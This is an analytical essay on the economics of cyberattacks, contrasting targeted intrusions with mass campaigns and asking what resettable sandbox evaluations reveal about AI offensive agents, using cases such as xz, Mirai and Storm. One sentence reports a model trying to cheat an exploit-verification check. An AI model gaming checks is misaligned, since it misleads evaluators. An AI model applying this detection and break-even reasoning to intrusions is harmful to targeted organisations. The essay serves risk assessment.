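# Mass cyber campaigns, targeted intrusions and the cost of failures that cannot be undone

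## What a failed break-in costs an attacker

Attackers break into computer networks in two broad ways. In a targeted intrusion, the attacker tries to get into one particular organisation because no other victim will do. In a mass campaign, the attacker tries many victims and settles for whichever ones can be broken into. A spy who wants one ministry's files needs a targeted intrusion. Botnet operators, who collect hijacked machines and use them together, run mass campaigns. So do many ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and sell back the key.

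Attackers have started to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Researchers mostly test how dangerous these agents are in sandboxes, where an agent can start again after a mistake, but an intruder who makes a mistake inside a real company may never get back in. How much that matters depends on what else the intruder loses, which can be very different for a spy and a botnet operator.

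The theft from Drift on April 1, 2026 illustrates how much work a targeted intrusion can take. Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as software on the Solana blockchain. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the thieves began meeting Drift's staff in person in the autumn of 2025, posing as a trading firm. They went to conferences, took part in working sessions, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then tricked two of the five people who controlled the platform into signing that control away, and took about $285 million within minutes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Drift called the theft "an attack six months in the making" and attributed it with medium confidence to a North Korean state group. Had somebody at Drift seen through the trading firm in February, most of that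 work would have been wasted, because the friendships the thieves had built with Drift's staff would not have helped them rob another exchange.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a campaign that ran from January 11 to February 18, 2026. A Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries by exploiting weak passwords and using commercial AI services for plans and tools. The operator wasn't especially skilled. The operator's own notes record repeated failures against patched or closed-off systems, and the operator left well-defended networks for easier targets. AWS describes no penalty for those failures beyond the effort they took.

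### What a failure can destroy

The attempt cost is what an attacker spends on each try, whether or not it works, including computing, labour and rented servers. For an AI agent, much of this cost is tokens, the units of text in which providers measure and price a model's use, and the bill can be small. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes having agents write working attacks on a small JavaScript interpreter. A run of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, and the agents solved most of the tasks in under an hour.

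The failure loss is whatever a failed attempt destroys beyond the attempt cost. The simplest example is access the attacker has already gained. If a defender notices the intruder and closes the stolen account, the intruder loses weeks of undetected progress through the network. The attacker may also lose the chance to try that target again, since a company that has just caught an intruder is likely to change its passwords and watch more closely. The operator of the firewall campaign would have lost one device out of hundreds this way, while the Drift thieves would have lost the whole prize.

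An attacker can also lose a secret tool. Some break-ins depend on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about (a zero-day), and once an attack reveals the flaw, the maker can repair it for every customer at once. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, describe such a tool by two numbers. Its stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its persistence is the chance that it will still work if the attacker doesn't. An unused tool may stop working anyway, so the loss from using it depends only on the difference between the two. For example, if a hypothetical tool worth $1 million had a persistence of 90% and a stealth of 50%, using it now would cost the attacker about $400,000 in future value, before any discount for time. The attacker may not lose the tool quickly. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for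 zero-day attacks. In their model, criminals whose potential gain stays about the same from day to day, such as thieves of credit card data, do best to use the tool immediately and keep using it until it stops working.

Schechter and Smith (2003) calculate the same loss differently in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*. They consider a thief who uses one secret flaw to rob many victims, and they distinguish three outcomes that are often all called "failure": the attack doesn't reach the loot, the attack exposes the flaw, or the police catch the thief. A thief who reaches the loot can still expose the flaw or be caught. If all victims are alike, the flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that each theft exposes it. A flaw that earns $20,000 per theft (again an invented figure) with a 5% chance of exposure is therefore worth $400,000. Doubling the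 chance of exposure halves that value, even if no more attacks fail.

An attacker can also lose anonymity. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) estimates the cost of this in a worked example where a business floods a competitor's systems with traffic. It puts the chance of detection at 0.2% per attack, a figure from expert judgement, and the average cost of detection at €2.43 million in lost reputation, compensation and legal trouble. The expected cost is therefore nearly €4,900 per attack. At a flat 0.2% each, a hundred attacks carry an 18% chance of at least one detection. Most attackers have less to fear than this hypothetical business because, as the same paper notes, the victims of most cyberattacks never learn who did it, and no prosecution follows.

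### What a reset gives back

Testers usually try out an AI agent on a whole network in a cyber range, a simulated computer network that they can attack and then reset. The glossary entry *cyber range* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "sandbox". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps from first look to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The range had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch for an attack and respond while it is under way, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have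 set off an alarm.

Resetting such a range restores nearly everything that a failure can destroy. The target is unsuspecting again, the secret flaw is still secret, and nobody was ever hunting for the operator. Access won during the failed run is gone, but the agent can win it back by the same route. Only the attempt cost stays spent. (A reset can take something away as well. In the standard set-up the agent's memory starts blank on each try, whereas a human burglar remembers which window had the alarm.)

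In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) treats a state as irreversible when no sequence of permitted actions leads back to the starting conditions. If every step carries some risk of entering such a state, the total risk grows the longer the software runs. At 1% a step, only about 37% of runs would get through a hundred steps without entering one. Regular resets limit the damage. In a break-in, a failure is irreversible if the attacker cannot return to the earlier position and try again.

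A failure can be permanent without setting the attacker back much. If a firewall's owner changes the password, the attacker is shut out of that firewall, perhaps forever, but an attacker with thousands more on the list may not even notice. The argument over sandbox tests depends largely on how often permanent failures do the attacker little harm.

### When an attempt pays

An attacker who is in it for the money has to come out ahead on average, a constraint that *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* makes the starting point for its account of online crime. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and then brings in a value *V*. If it fails, it destroys *L*, the failure loss. Either way it costs *c*, the attempt cost. The average profit is positive when

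*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > 0

and a little rearranging gives

*p* > (*c* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate, the lowest chance of success at which an attacker does not expect a net loss. Schechter and Smith's formula for the profit from a single theft has much the same form, with the fine for a convicted thief in place of the failure loss.

Two invented cases show how much the break-even success rate can vary. In the first, a mass attacker spends $5 on each try, loses nothing more when it fails, and makes $500 when it works. The break-even rate is 5/500, or 1%. A thousand tries cost $5,000 and ten successes bring in $5,000, so the attacker breaks even despite 990 failures. The $5 figure is realistic, since The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes a campaign against more than 1,200 websites in which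 tokens cost roughly that much per site.

The second attacker targets one organisation. An attempt costs $50,000, success is worth $2 million, and failure destroys $500,000 worth of access, tools and preparation. The break-even success rate is 550,000/2,500,000, or 22%. Most of that comes from the failure loss. Without that loss, the threshold would be 2.5%, not far from the mass attacker's 1%.

Conversely, adding a loss of only $50 per failure raises the mass attacker's threshold success rate from 1% to 10%, because an attacker who fails 99 times out of 100 pays for each of those failures. Mass campaigns can therefore be worthwhile at very low success rates, but only if each failure costs almost nothing.

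The rule simplifies in two ways that matter. First, it counts *L* only when an attempt fails, but a successful theft can expose a secret flaw just as surely as a failed one. An attacker who expects to lose the tool either way should include that loss in *c*. Second, the rule is based on averages. A state that wants one particular file may be willing to lose money on the attempt, and an attacker with only one chance at a target can't rely on good and bad luck evening out over many attempts.

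### One try or many

Whether an attacker can try again after a failure depends partly on the environment. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions, so an attacker cannot repeat an attempt from the same starting point. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, give the example of a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. A resettable environment, which they call "non-stateful", lets an attacker try any number of times under identical conditions, as when an attacker copies a program and analyzes it on a private machine.

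Test scores come in two corresponding forms. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a task in one try, and pass@k is the chance of solving it in at least one of *k* tries. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a pass@10 of 65%, which is its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers often estimate pass@*k* from a batch of recorded runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which gives a pass@1 of 30%, and a random pair of those runs would include at least one success 53% of the time. For stateful environments, Wei and colleagues assume a *k* of one, including in their own experiment.

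Sandbox results may overstate what an attacker could do against one well-guarded organisation, because an agent can fail in a sandbox without consequences. Heelan separates work that an agent can finish offline, such as writing an attack and checking that it runs, from work inside a live network, where one wrong action can get the agent thrown out and perhaps ruin the operation. Heelan's own experiments tested offline work, and Heelan says they are weaker evidence about live networks. AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

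For a mass campaign, the error may run in the opposite direction. Wei and colleagues count an environment as resettable if the attacker has many duplicates of it. Thousands of firewalls with the same weak passwords come fairly close to that, because an attacker who fails at one can try another. A pass@1 of 2% is twice what the invented mass attacker needs to break even. That comparison holds only if the attempts are independent, and they may not be, since getting caught at one target could make failure at others more likely. Mythos Preview's 30% is above the 22% that the invented targeted attacker needs, but the model achieved that score on a network that nobody was monitoring.

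## The view that one mistake ends the operation

If one mistake can end an operation, an agent that does well in a sandbox where it can recover from mistakes may still fail against a well-guarded victim. Heelan clearly explained the reasoning behind this view in a January 2026 essay. The essay is mainly about Heelan's expectation that tokens, rather than the supply of skilled hackers, will soon limit how many networks a state or a gang can break into. Heelan raises the danger of fatal mistakes as a possible exception.

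### What an agent can work out in private

Heelan gave the agents a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and asked them to turn it into working attacks, or exploits. Some agents ran on Opus 4.5 and others on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The six scenarios had different goals and different defences switched on. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. GPT-5.2's successful run on the hardest task took just over three hours and cost about $50.

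Heelan argues that money buys results like these when a task meets two conditions. The first is that an agent can search for the solution by itself, which requires tools, somewhere to try things out, and enough skill to learn from what goes wrong. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post, describes agents that start from a bug that only crashes a program and improve the attack step by step until it works.

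The second condition is verification, a fast and accurate way to check a solution without asking a human. Exploits are easy to check. In one scenario, the agent had to make the QuickJS interpreter open an outside connection, which it normally cannot do, so a connection to the test program meant the exploit had worked. The check has to be strict because agents sometimes look for a way around it. According to heise online's *AI and Security*, Heelan caught one of the models trying to cheat.

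QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, as Heelan concedes. Researchers have since set harder tasks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists a benchmark called ExploitGym with 898 such tasks, including some in Chrome's JavaScript engine and some in the Linux kernel. The review also warns that scores on such benchmarks don't estimate real-world risk.

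### What has to happen in the live network

Heelan's third property of tasks separates live work from offline work. In live work, the agent must search for the solution in the real environment, where some actions end the search permanently. Heelan lists four parts of an intrusion with this property: using an exploit to get in, moving between machines, keeping access, and using that access to spy. An agent working on a private machine cannot learn whether someone is watching the server it is about to attack.

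Extra tokens buy less in such an environment. Suppose each try at some task has a 10% chance of success. Offline, fifty independent tries give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that in the live network each try also has a 10% chance of getting the agent thrown out. The chance that success comes first is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, however many tokens the attacker can afford. In general, if each try succeeds with probability *s* and ends the operation with probability *d*, the chance of ever succeeding cannot exceed

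*s*/(*s* + *d*).

An attacker can raise that ceiling only by getting better at the task or at avoiding detection. Agents don't seem to avoid detection by default. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) gave eight models hacking tasks without asking them to be discreet, and no model both finished the task and stayed undetected in more than 54% of runs.

Heelan leaves open the possibility that AI agents could do live work. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, face a similar problem, because one wrong command can delete a database that customers are using. If AI can learn that job, Heelan would expect it to be able to learn to move around in somebody else's network. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job, and suggested watching for one as an early warning. Intrusion is probably a little harder for agents than this comparison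 suggests, because nobody is trying to catch a maintenance agent, and a company with a backup can restore a deleted database.

### How small risks add up

If an intrusion takes *n* steps and each carries a chance *q* of fatal detection, the chance of getting through all of them undetected is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. If each step carried a 5% chance of fatal detection, 19% of operations would survive to the end. At 1% per step, 72% would survive, and at 10%, only about 3%. The hypothetical targeted attacker needed a 22% chance of success to break even, so it could not make money at 5% per step, even if its agent never failed in any other way.

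These detection rates are made up, and the formula unrealistically assumes that all steps are equally risky and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Reading a file on a machine the intruder already controls, for example, is usually quieter than guessing passwords. But uneven risk doesn't help the attacker by itself. If 16 steps carry a 10% risk and the other 16 carry none, the average is still 5%, and the chance of survival falls slightly, to about 18.5%. Uneven risk helps only an attacker who knows which steps are dangerous and can avoid or prepare for them.

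The assumption of independence matters much more. Some companies monitor their networks closely and others barely do. Suppose half of all targets never notice an intruder, while the other half have a 10% chance of catching one at each step. The average risk at the first step is again 5%, but now about 52% of operations survive, nearly all of them at companies that never notice intruders. This does little to help a spy who needs one ministry's files, because the spy can't choose how alert the ministry is.

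Dependence between steps can also hurt the attacker. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk until the eighth sets off an alarm. The defenders then start searching, and the risk rises to 10% per step. The operation's chance of survival drops from 72% to about 7%. Only experiments with active defenders can show which of these patterns is more realistic.

The formula also assumes that every detection ends the operation. If defenders notice 5% of steps but act on only half of those, the operation's chance of surviving is 44%, more than double the original figure. So the view depends heavily on how often defenders act on what they notice.

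### Two years of work and half a second

In 2024 an attacker lost more than two years of preparation after some logins took half a second too long. The target was xz, a free compression library that many Linux systems use. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the operation from public records. Somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless contribution in October 2021 and later sent many useful ones. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, probably fake, began badgering the project's overstretched volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly.

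Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor on February 24, 2024. On several popular kinds of Linux, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer who was not a security researcher, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processing power. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He alerted Debian privately on March 28, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. The backdoor had been public for 33 days and had barely spread beyond pre-release systems. Jia Tan lost the backdoor, the position in the project and the trust that had taken a long time to build.

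The case fits the view well, with two complications. The operation had already survived one mistake. By March 4, testers at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, were seeing memory errors caused by the backdoor, and five days later Jia Tan released a corrected version with a false explanation. This kept the backdoor hidden for less than three weeks. Freund had also noticed memory errors, which helped lead to its discovery.

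The other complication is that xz was not a targeted intrusion. The backdoor would have opened a great many machines, and the attacker may not have cared much about any one of them. But an attacker with thousands of possible victims can still depend on a single thing that is very hard to replace, in this case Jia Tan's reputation in the xz project.

### Speed, intensity and control

Jia Tan may also have been in a hurry. On February 29 a developer proposed a change to another part of Linux that would have disabled the backdoor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* cites the researcher Kevin Beaumont's guess that the attacker knew of this change in advance and sped up because of it. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers a theory of why haste is so risky in covert operations. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) argues that a cyber operation works by secretly turning a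 victim's own systems against the victim, so discovery "typically means failure", since the victim can then delete the intruder's software and repair the flaw that let it in.

Maschmeyer argues that the effort of staying hidden limits an operation's speed, its intensity, and the attacker's control over the systems and what happens to them. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it reaches. Improving one of the three tends to worsen the others. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes, while one who spreads to more machines gives more people a chance to notice. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer victims.

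Maschmeyer tests the theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, which he attributes to groups with Russian state backing. In 2015 hackers cut power to 230,000 people after 19 months of work, and engineers restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. A more ambitious attack on Kyiv's grid in 2016 took 31 months to prepare and caused a 75-minute outage. In 2017 the same group needed six months for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread by itself. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine but also reached 65 countries, including Russia, and led to American sanctions and indictments. The group spent twelve months on BadRabbit, a more controllable program that struck four months after NotPetya, hit about 200 targets and achieved very little.

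These cases support the trade-off better than the idea that one discovery ends an operation. Maschmeyer records premature discovery in three of the five operations (both grid attacks and NotPetya), and all three still caused at least part of the intended disruption. The power companies hit in 2015 had all found signs of the intruders months earlier, but none reported them or acted on them. Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success there mainly to luck, but targeted attackers may often be that lucky if companies are slow to act on warnings.

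Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar, accepts the trade-offs but doubts that they constrain every attacker. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he treats secrecy as a fourth thing that attackers can trade away. His example is Hafnium, a Chinese group that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft email servers and made little effort to hide. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that the group began quietly, with a few spying operations, and expanded only after a security firm had detected it. Microsoft then repaired the flaws quickly. On that account, discovery ended the careful operation, but the hackers responded by taking as much as they could before the repair arrived. A spy who needs one particular victim can do the same only if what the spy wants is already within reach.

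Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about AI. Healey expects it to favour attackers, since few defenders can afford the best AI tools. Maschmeyer thinks new technology may change how much speed an attacker must give up for a given amount of control, but is unlikely to remove the trade-off. Agents that can study a target's software in hours would let attackers work faster, and Heelan's experiment suggests that they can already do some of this. It is less clear that they would reduce the need to stay hidden. Maschmeyer's theory covers only operations that disrupt or damage something. It leaves out espionage, one of the four live tasks on Heelan's list, although he thinks spies have to avoid discovery too.

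### Rehearsing on a copy

A patient attacker who would get only one try at the real target can build a copy and practice on it. The attacker can reset the copy after each failure and try hundreds of times. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is the best-known example. According to a January 2011 New York Times report relayed by Deccan Herald, Israel tested the worm on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. An American expert on nuclear intelligence credited the worm's effectiveness to those tests.

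China appears to have built a system for routinely rehearsing cyberattacks. NetAskari's *Critical strike* published leaked design papers for a platform called Expedition Cloud. The client wanted a library of templates for replicating the critical infrastructure of rivals around the South China Sea and Indochina. According to The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, one team maps the replica network and a second attacks it, while the platform logs every action so that analysts can compare repeated runs. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told The Record that such practice reduces the time hackers must spend inside the real target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that defenders may face attacks that Chinese teams have practised on replicas of their networks.

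Rehearsing on a copy of the target could greatly improve an attacker's odds. Suppose it lets the attacker skip 22 of the 32 live steps, or makes them safe, and leaves ten steps with a 5% risk each. The chance of survival rises from 19% to 60%, or to 82% if practice also cuts the risk of each remaining step to 2%. An AI agent would be well suited to rehearsal because it can repeat a run all night with small variations. The claim that live intrusions allow no trial and error is therefore too strong, though how much practice helps depends on how closely the copy resembles the target.

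An attacker usually has to look inside a private network before copying it in detail. The sequence Cary describes begins with a real intrusion to gather information, and the attacker cannot fully rehearse that step. The attacker may also miss something. After 31 months of preparation, the hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid had overlooked how one type of equipment read network addresses, and some of their commands were nonsense. Those who tried to sabotage Ukraine's 2014 election did not notice that the election commission could restore its systems from backups.

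Targets also change after the attacker has copied them for testing. Maschmeyer recounts that a few days before NotPetya struck, the Ukrainian software company whose updates carried it sent its customers a clean version, apparently to the attackers' surprise. A test also covers only what the testers think to include. Stuxnet worked on the centrifuges, but it also spread far beyond the Iranian plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus found it.

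People are the hardest part of a target to copy. Linux is free, so Jia Tan could have practised on exact copies of the systems that the backdoor was meant to enter, but practice would not have revealed that Freund would investigate slow logins. Defenders have no specified role in the Expedition Cloud papers that The Record reviewed, although a design diagram that NetAskari found does list exercises between attacking and defending teams. Those exercises would show only how the stand-ins react, and the real target's staff may be more alert or may ignore the alarm.

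## The view that mass attackers pay only for attempts

Jia Tan could not replace the reputation that the xz backdoor depended on, but an attacker who will settle for any victim may have nothing comparable to lose. On this view, attackers who fail in a mass campaign lose only what they spent on that attempt, so they can fail nearly every time and still make money. The economic argument comes mostly from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley tried to explain why attackers seemed to harm only a small fraction each year of the nearly two billion people online, even though many of those people neglected basic precautions.

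### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley sorts attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Once a criminal has the equipment in place, sending 10 million fraudulent emails costs barely more than sending 5 million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so attacking twice as many victims costs twice as much. Herley also calls these attacks "targeted", a broader sense of the word than in "targeted intrusion". For Herley, a swindler who writes a thousand personal letters is a targeted attacker, even if the swindler doesn't care which recipients respond.

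An attacker who reaches *N* people, succeeds with a fraction *Y* of them and takes an average of *V* from each victim collects *N* × *Y* × *V*. Herley compares *N* for mass and targeted attackers using a real spam campaign in which about 350 million emails brought in about $2,800, and assumes that the campaign just covered its costs. For the same $2,800, an attacker who spends an hour on each person, at the American minimum wage, can reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

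The targeted attacker has to make up the difference with a higher success rate or richer victims. Personal attention raised the success rate only 4.5-fold in one experiment that Herley cites, where generic fraudulent emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%. Herley concedes that spam succeeds so rarely that a skilled attacker might sometimes make up the difference through success rate alone, but that attacker would then be selling the same goods as the spammers. Mass attackers produce so many stolen passwords and hijacked computers that prices fall, while an hour of labour costs as much as before.

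The targeted attacker's remaining option is to find richer victims, and Herley argues that this requires value to be both concentrated and visible. Suppose a thousand people have $1 million between them and the attacker has time for ten. If everybody has the same amount, ten victims yield $10,000 at most. If ten people hold half of the money and the attacker knows who they are, they yield up to $500,000. If the attacker can't tell who they are, ten people picked at random still have only $10,000 between them on average. Wealth is very concentrated. By Herley's figures, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone.

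Mass attackers, by contrast, can spend almost nothing on each person. In Herley's spam example, a 4.5-fold increase in the success rate would justify spending only about $0.00002 more on each email. At the roughly $1 per million tokens that Heelan paid, that buys 20 tokens, or about one short sentence. Smaller models are much cheaper, so the same amount would buy more text from them.

### Why scammers mention Nigeria

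Most attackers fall between the spammer and the spy, and have to decide who is worth their effort. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), studies this choice through emails that promise a share of a stolen fortune in return for help and a fee. In one online catalogue of such emails, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% placed it elsewhere in West Africa. Naming Nigeria seems foolish, since many people now associate the country with this fraud.

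Herley argues that the first email takes almost no effort to send, while every reply begins a long correspondence that takes real work. The scammer loses little when a sceptical person deletes the email, but loses three weeks of work when one replies, exchanges messages for that long and then backs out. An absurd story discourages sceptical people from replying, so most of those who do reply are unusually gullible. The scammer accepts that an enormous number of people will ignore the email in order to avoid long correspondences that bring in no money.

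Herley treats the choice of victims as a classification problem, like a medical test. A person is viable if attacking them would turn a profit, and the attacker can't be sure who is viable without trying. A rich person isn't viable if the attacker has no way to get the money out. Attacking someone who isn't viable is a false positive, and leaving a viable person alone is a false negative. Only the false positive costs the attacker money directly.

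Suppose a fraction *d* of a population is viable. Each success brings a net gain of *G*, and each fruitless attempt costs *C*. An attacker who goes after everybody makes an average profit per person of

*dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*.

This is positive when *d*(*G* + *C*) is greater than *C*, which means that

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the break-even density of viable victims. It equals the general break-even success rate when the failure loss is zero, because *G* is the attacker's takings minus the cost of the attempt. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to net 99 times the cost of a fruitless attempt for the attacker to break even. If attempts cost nothing, the attack would be profitable with any viable victims.

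### What cheaper attempts change

With a net gain of $500 and an attempt cost of $50, the break-even density is 50/550, or 9.1%. Cutting the cost to $5 lowers it to 5/505, or 1.0%. Attacking 10,000 people, of whom 2% are viable, would lose about $390,000 at $50 per attempt but make about $51,000 at $5. The lower cost makes the attack profitable even though these people are no easier to break into than before.

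AI agents could cause this kind of change because they can do work on each victim that used to take a person's time. If an agent can do a job for $5 in tokens that would take a human an hour or two, replacing the human could easily cut the cost tenfold. Many people and small organisations would then be worth attacking for the first time, even if the agents were no more skilled than the people they replaced.

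An attacker who can guess which people are viable doesn't have to attack everybody, but when attempts get cheaper, it is rational to attack more people and fail more often. Suppose 1% of people are viable, a success nets $450 and a fruitless attempt costs $50. The attacker can study people in advance and, given one viable person and one who isn't, can tell which is which 90% of the time. In Herley's model, this attacker makes the most money by attacking only the most promising 1.6% of people, which catches 34% of the viable ones and takes about five attempts per success. If the cost of a fruitless attempt falls to $5, the best strategy in the same model is to attack about 17.5% of people, which catches about 80% of the viable ones and takes about 22 attempts per success.

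Cheap agents could also weaken the protection people get from their differences. In the $50 example, one method of attack works on every viable person. Herley calculates that if each method worked on only a twentieth of them, the attacker would have to run twenty campaigns, which together would catch about 2% of the viable people instead of 34%. The total falls because each campaign has to search the whole population for much rarer victims. An agent that could work out which method suits each victim would let the attacker run a single campaign again.

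A low break-even density helps only attackers with enough money to keep trying until they succeed. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker averages one success per thousand tries, at $20 each. The first thousand tries would all fail 37% of the time, losing the attacker $20,000. An attacker with only $10,000 would run out of money before the first success about 60% of the time. Herley argues that attackers with small budgets must therefore be much choosier than the averages suggest, especially since they can't tell whether their failures come from bad luck or a poor plan. If each try cost $2, the same $10,000 would pay for 5,000 tries, and the chance that all of them fail would be under 1%.

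But agents don't make an attack scalable in Herley's sense. If an agent uses $5 of tokens on each website, attacking a thousand websites still costs ten times as much as attacking a hundred. Sending a million spam emails typically cost $80 in 2008, so $5 would have paid for more than 60,000. Because agents are cheap compared with people but very expensive compared with spam, evidence about spam can show how much failure a mass attacker will tolerate in an extreme case, but not how much an agent's operator can afford.

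### Twelve million emails for one sale

The best measurement of that extreme case is in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), the likely source of the numbers in Herley's spam example. Spammers don't publish their financial records, so the researchers infiltrated Storm, a large botnet that sent spam. Storm's operators sent instructions to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and altered some of the instructions so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One copy was an online pharmacy that showed an error message when visitors tried to pay for the items in their shopping basket. The researchers counted each such visitor as a sale.

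Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the botnet tried to send nearly 348 million of these pharmacy emails. About a quarter reached a mail server, and spam filters caught many of those. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the website and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. Almost all were for "male-enhancement" products. Together, the purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, a little under $100 each.

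Storm's operators evidently accepted this failure rate, but probably only because they sent the emails themselves. At the market price of almost $80 per million emails, finding one customer would have cost nearly $1,000, about ten times what the customer spent. The spammers probably also had to share the revenue with the pharmacy, so Kanich and colleagues estimate that the price would have had to be about 20 times lower before it was worth paying someone to send the emails. They suspect that the botnet's owners also ran the pharmacy campaign. The researchers' machines handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, and the whole operation might have brought in around $3.5 million a year.

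These prices also weaken Herley's comparison a little, because it assumes that the campaign cost only as much as it earned. If it cost the market price instead, the minimum-wage attacker could reach about 3,800 people for the same money, and the spammer's advantage in reach would fall from 900,000 to one to about 90,000 to one. A success rate 4.5 times higher would still be far too small to make up for that.

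Failures in the Storm campaign caused the attackers some loss. Mail providers use shared blacklists to refuse email from computers known to send spam, and 81% of the hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on one such list. Of the computers that were listed only after the researchers first saw them at work, half were listed within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted less of a computer's spam after it was listed, so the computer lost some of its value to the attackers, which is a failure loss of a kind.

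The operators could easily replace such a computer, because Storm also sent emails that tricked people into installing its software. The researchers tested this with a harmless program and counted one installation for roughly every 180,000 to 265,000 emails, depending on the campaign. They estimate that such emails could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day to the whole botnet.

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their success rates to other campaigns. Twenty-eight sales are a small sample, and some buyers might not have completed their purchases. But even if the true rate were several times higher, the operators would still have failed millions of times for each sale.

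### Probing empty addresses

The Mirai botnet provides a measurement for break-ins similar to the one for spam, which fails when people ignore it. In 2016 Mirai took over home routers, cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying factory-set passwords on devices it found at random internet addresses. Its operators used the devices to flood websites and other services with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed the botnet for seven months using several sources of data, including decoy devices and records from companies it attacked.

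Researchers measured Mirai's spread with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet (IPv4) addresses with no real devices behind them that records all incoming traffic. Mirai's probes had an unusual numbering pattern. The researchers would have expected to see it about 86 times by chance, but they recorded 116.2 billion probes with it. All of these attempts failed because there was nothing to break into. The telescope covers about one in 900 IPv4 addresses, so if Mirai probed the rest at the same rate, it made roughly 100 trillion attempts.

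Despite this waste, Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. It held between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of that autumn and briefly reached 600,000 in late November. The operators could ignore failed probes because they didn't pay for them. Each newly infected device, though usually slow, searched for others using its owner's electricity and internet connection.

Even losing devices they had already taken over did Mirai's operators little harm. Restarting a device removed Mirai from it, as Antonakakis and colleagues explain. But a restarted camera that still had its factory password could be infected again by the next probe that reached it, so the operators could get it back without noticing they had lost it.

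The botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017. Deutsche Telekom had repaired its customers' routers soon after an attack on them the previous November, and one Colombian provider's network lost 98.5% of its infected devices, which suggests that the provider had acted too. Police also arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack. The operators probably suffered these losses because of the damage and attention the whole campaign caused. The view that mass attackers pay only for attempts fits individual probes very well, but it leaves out these losses.

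### Whether easy victims are worth having

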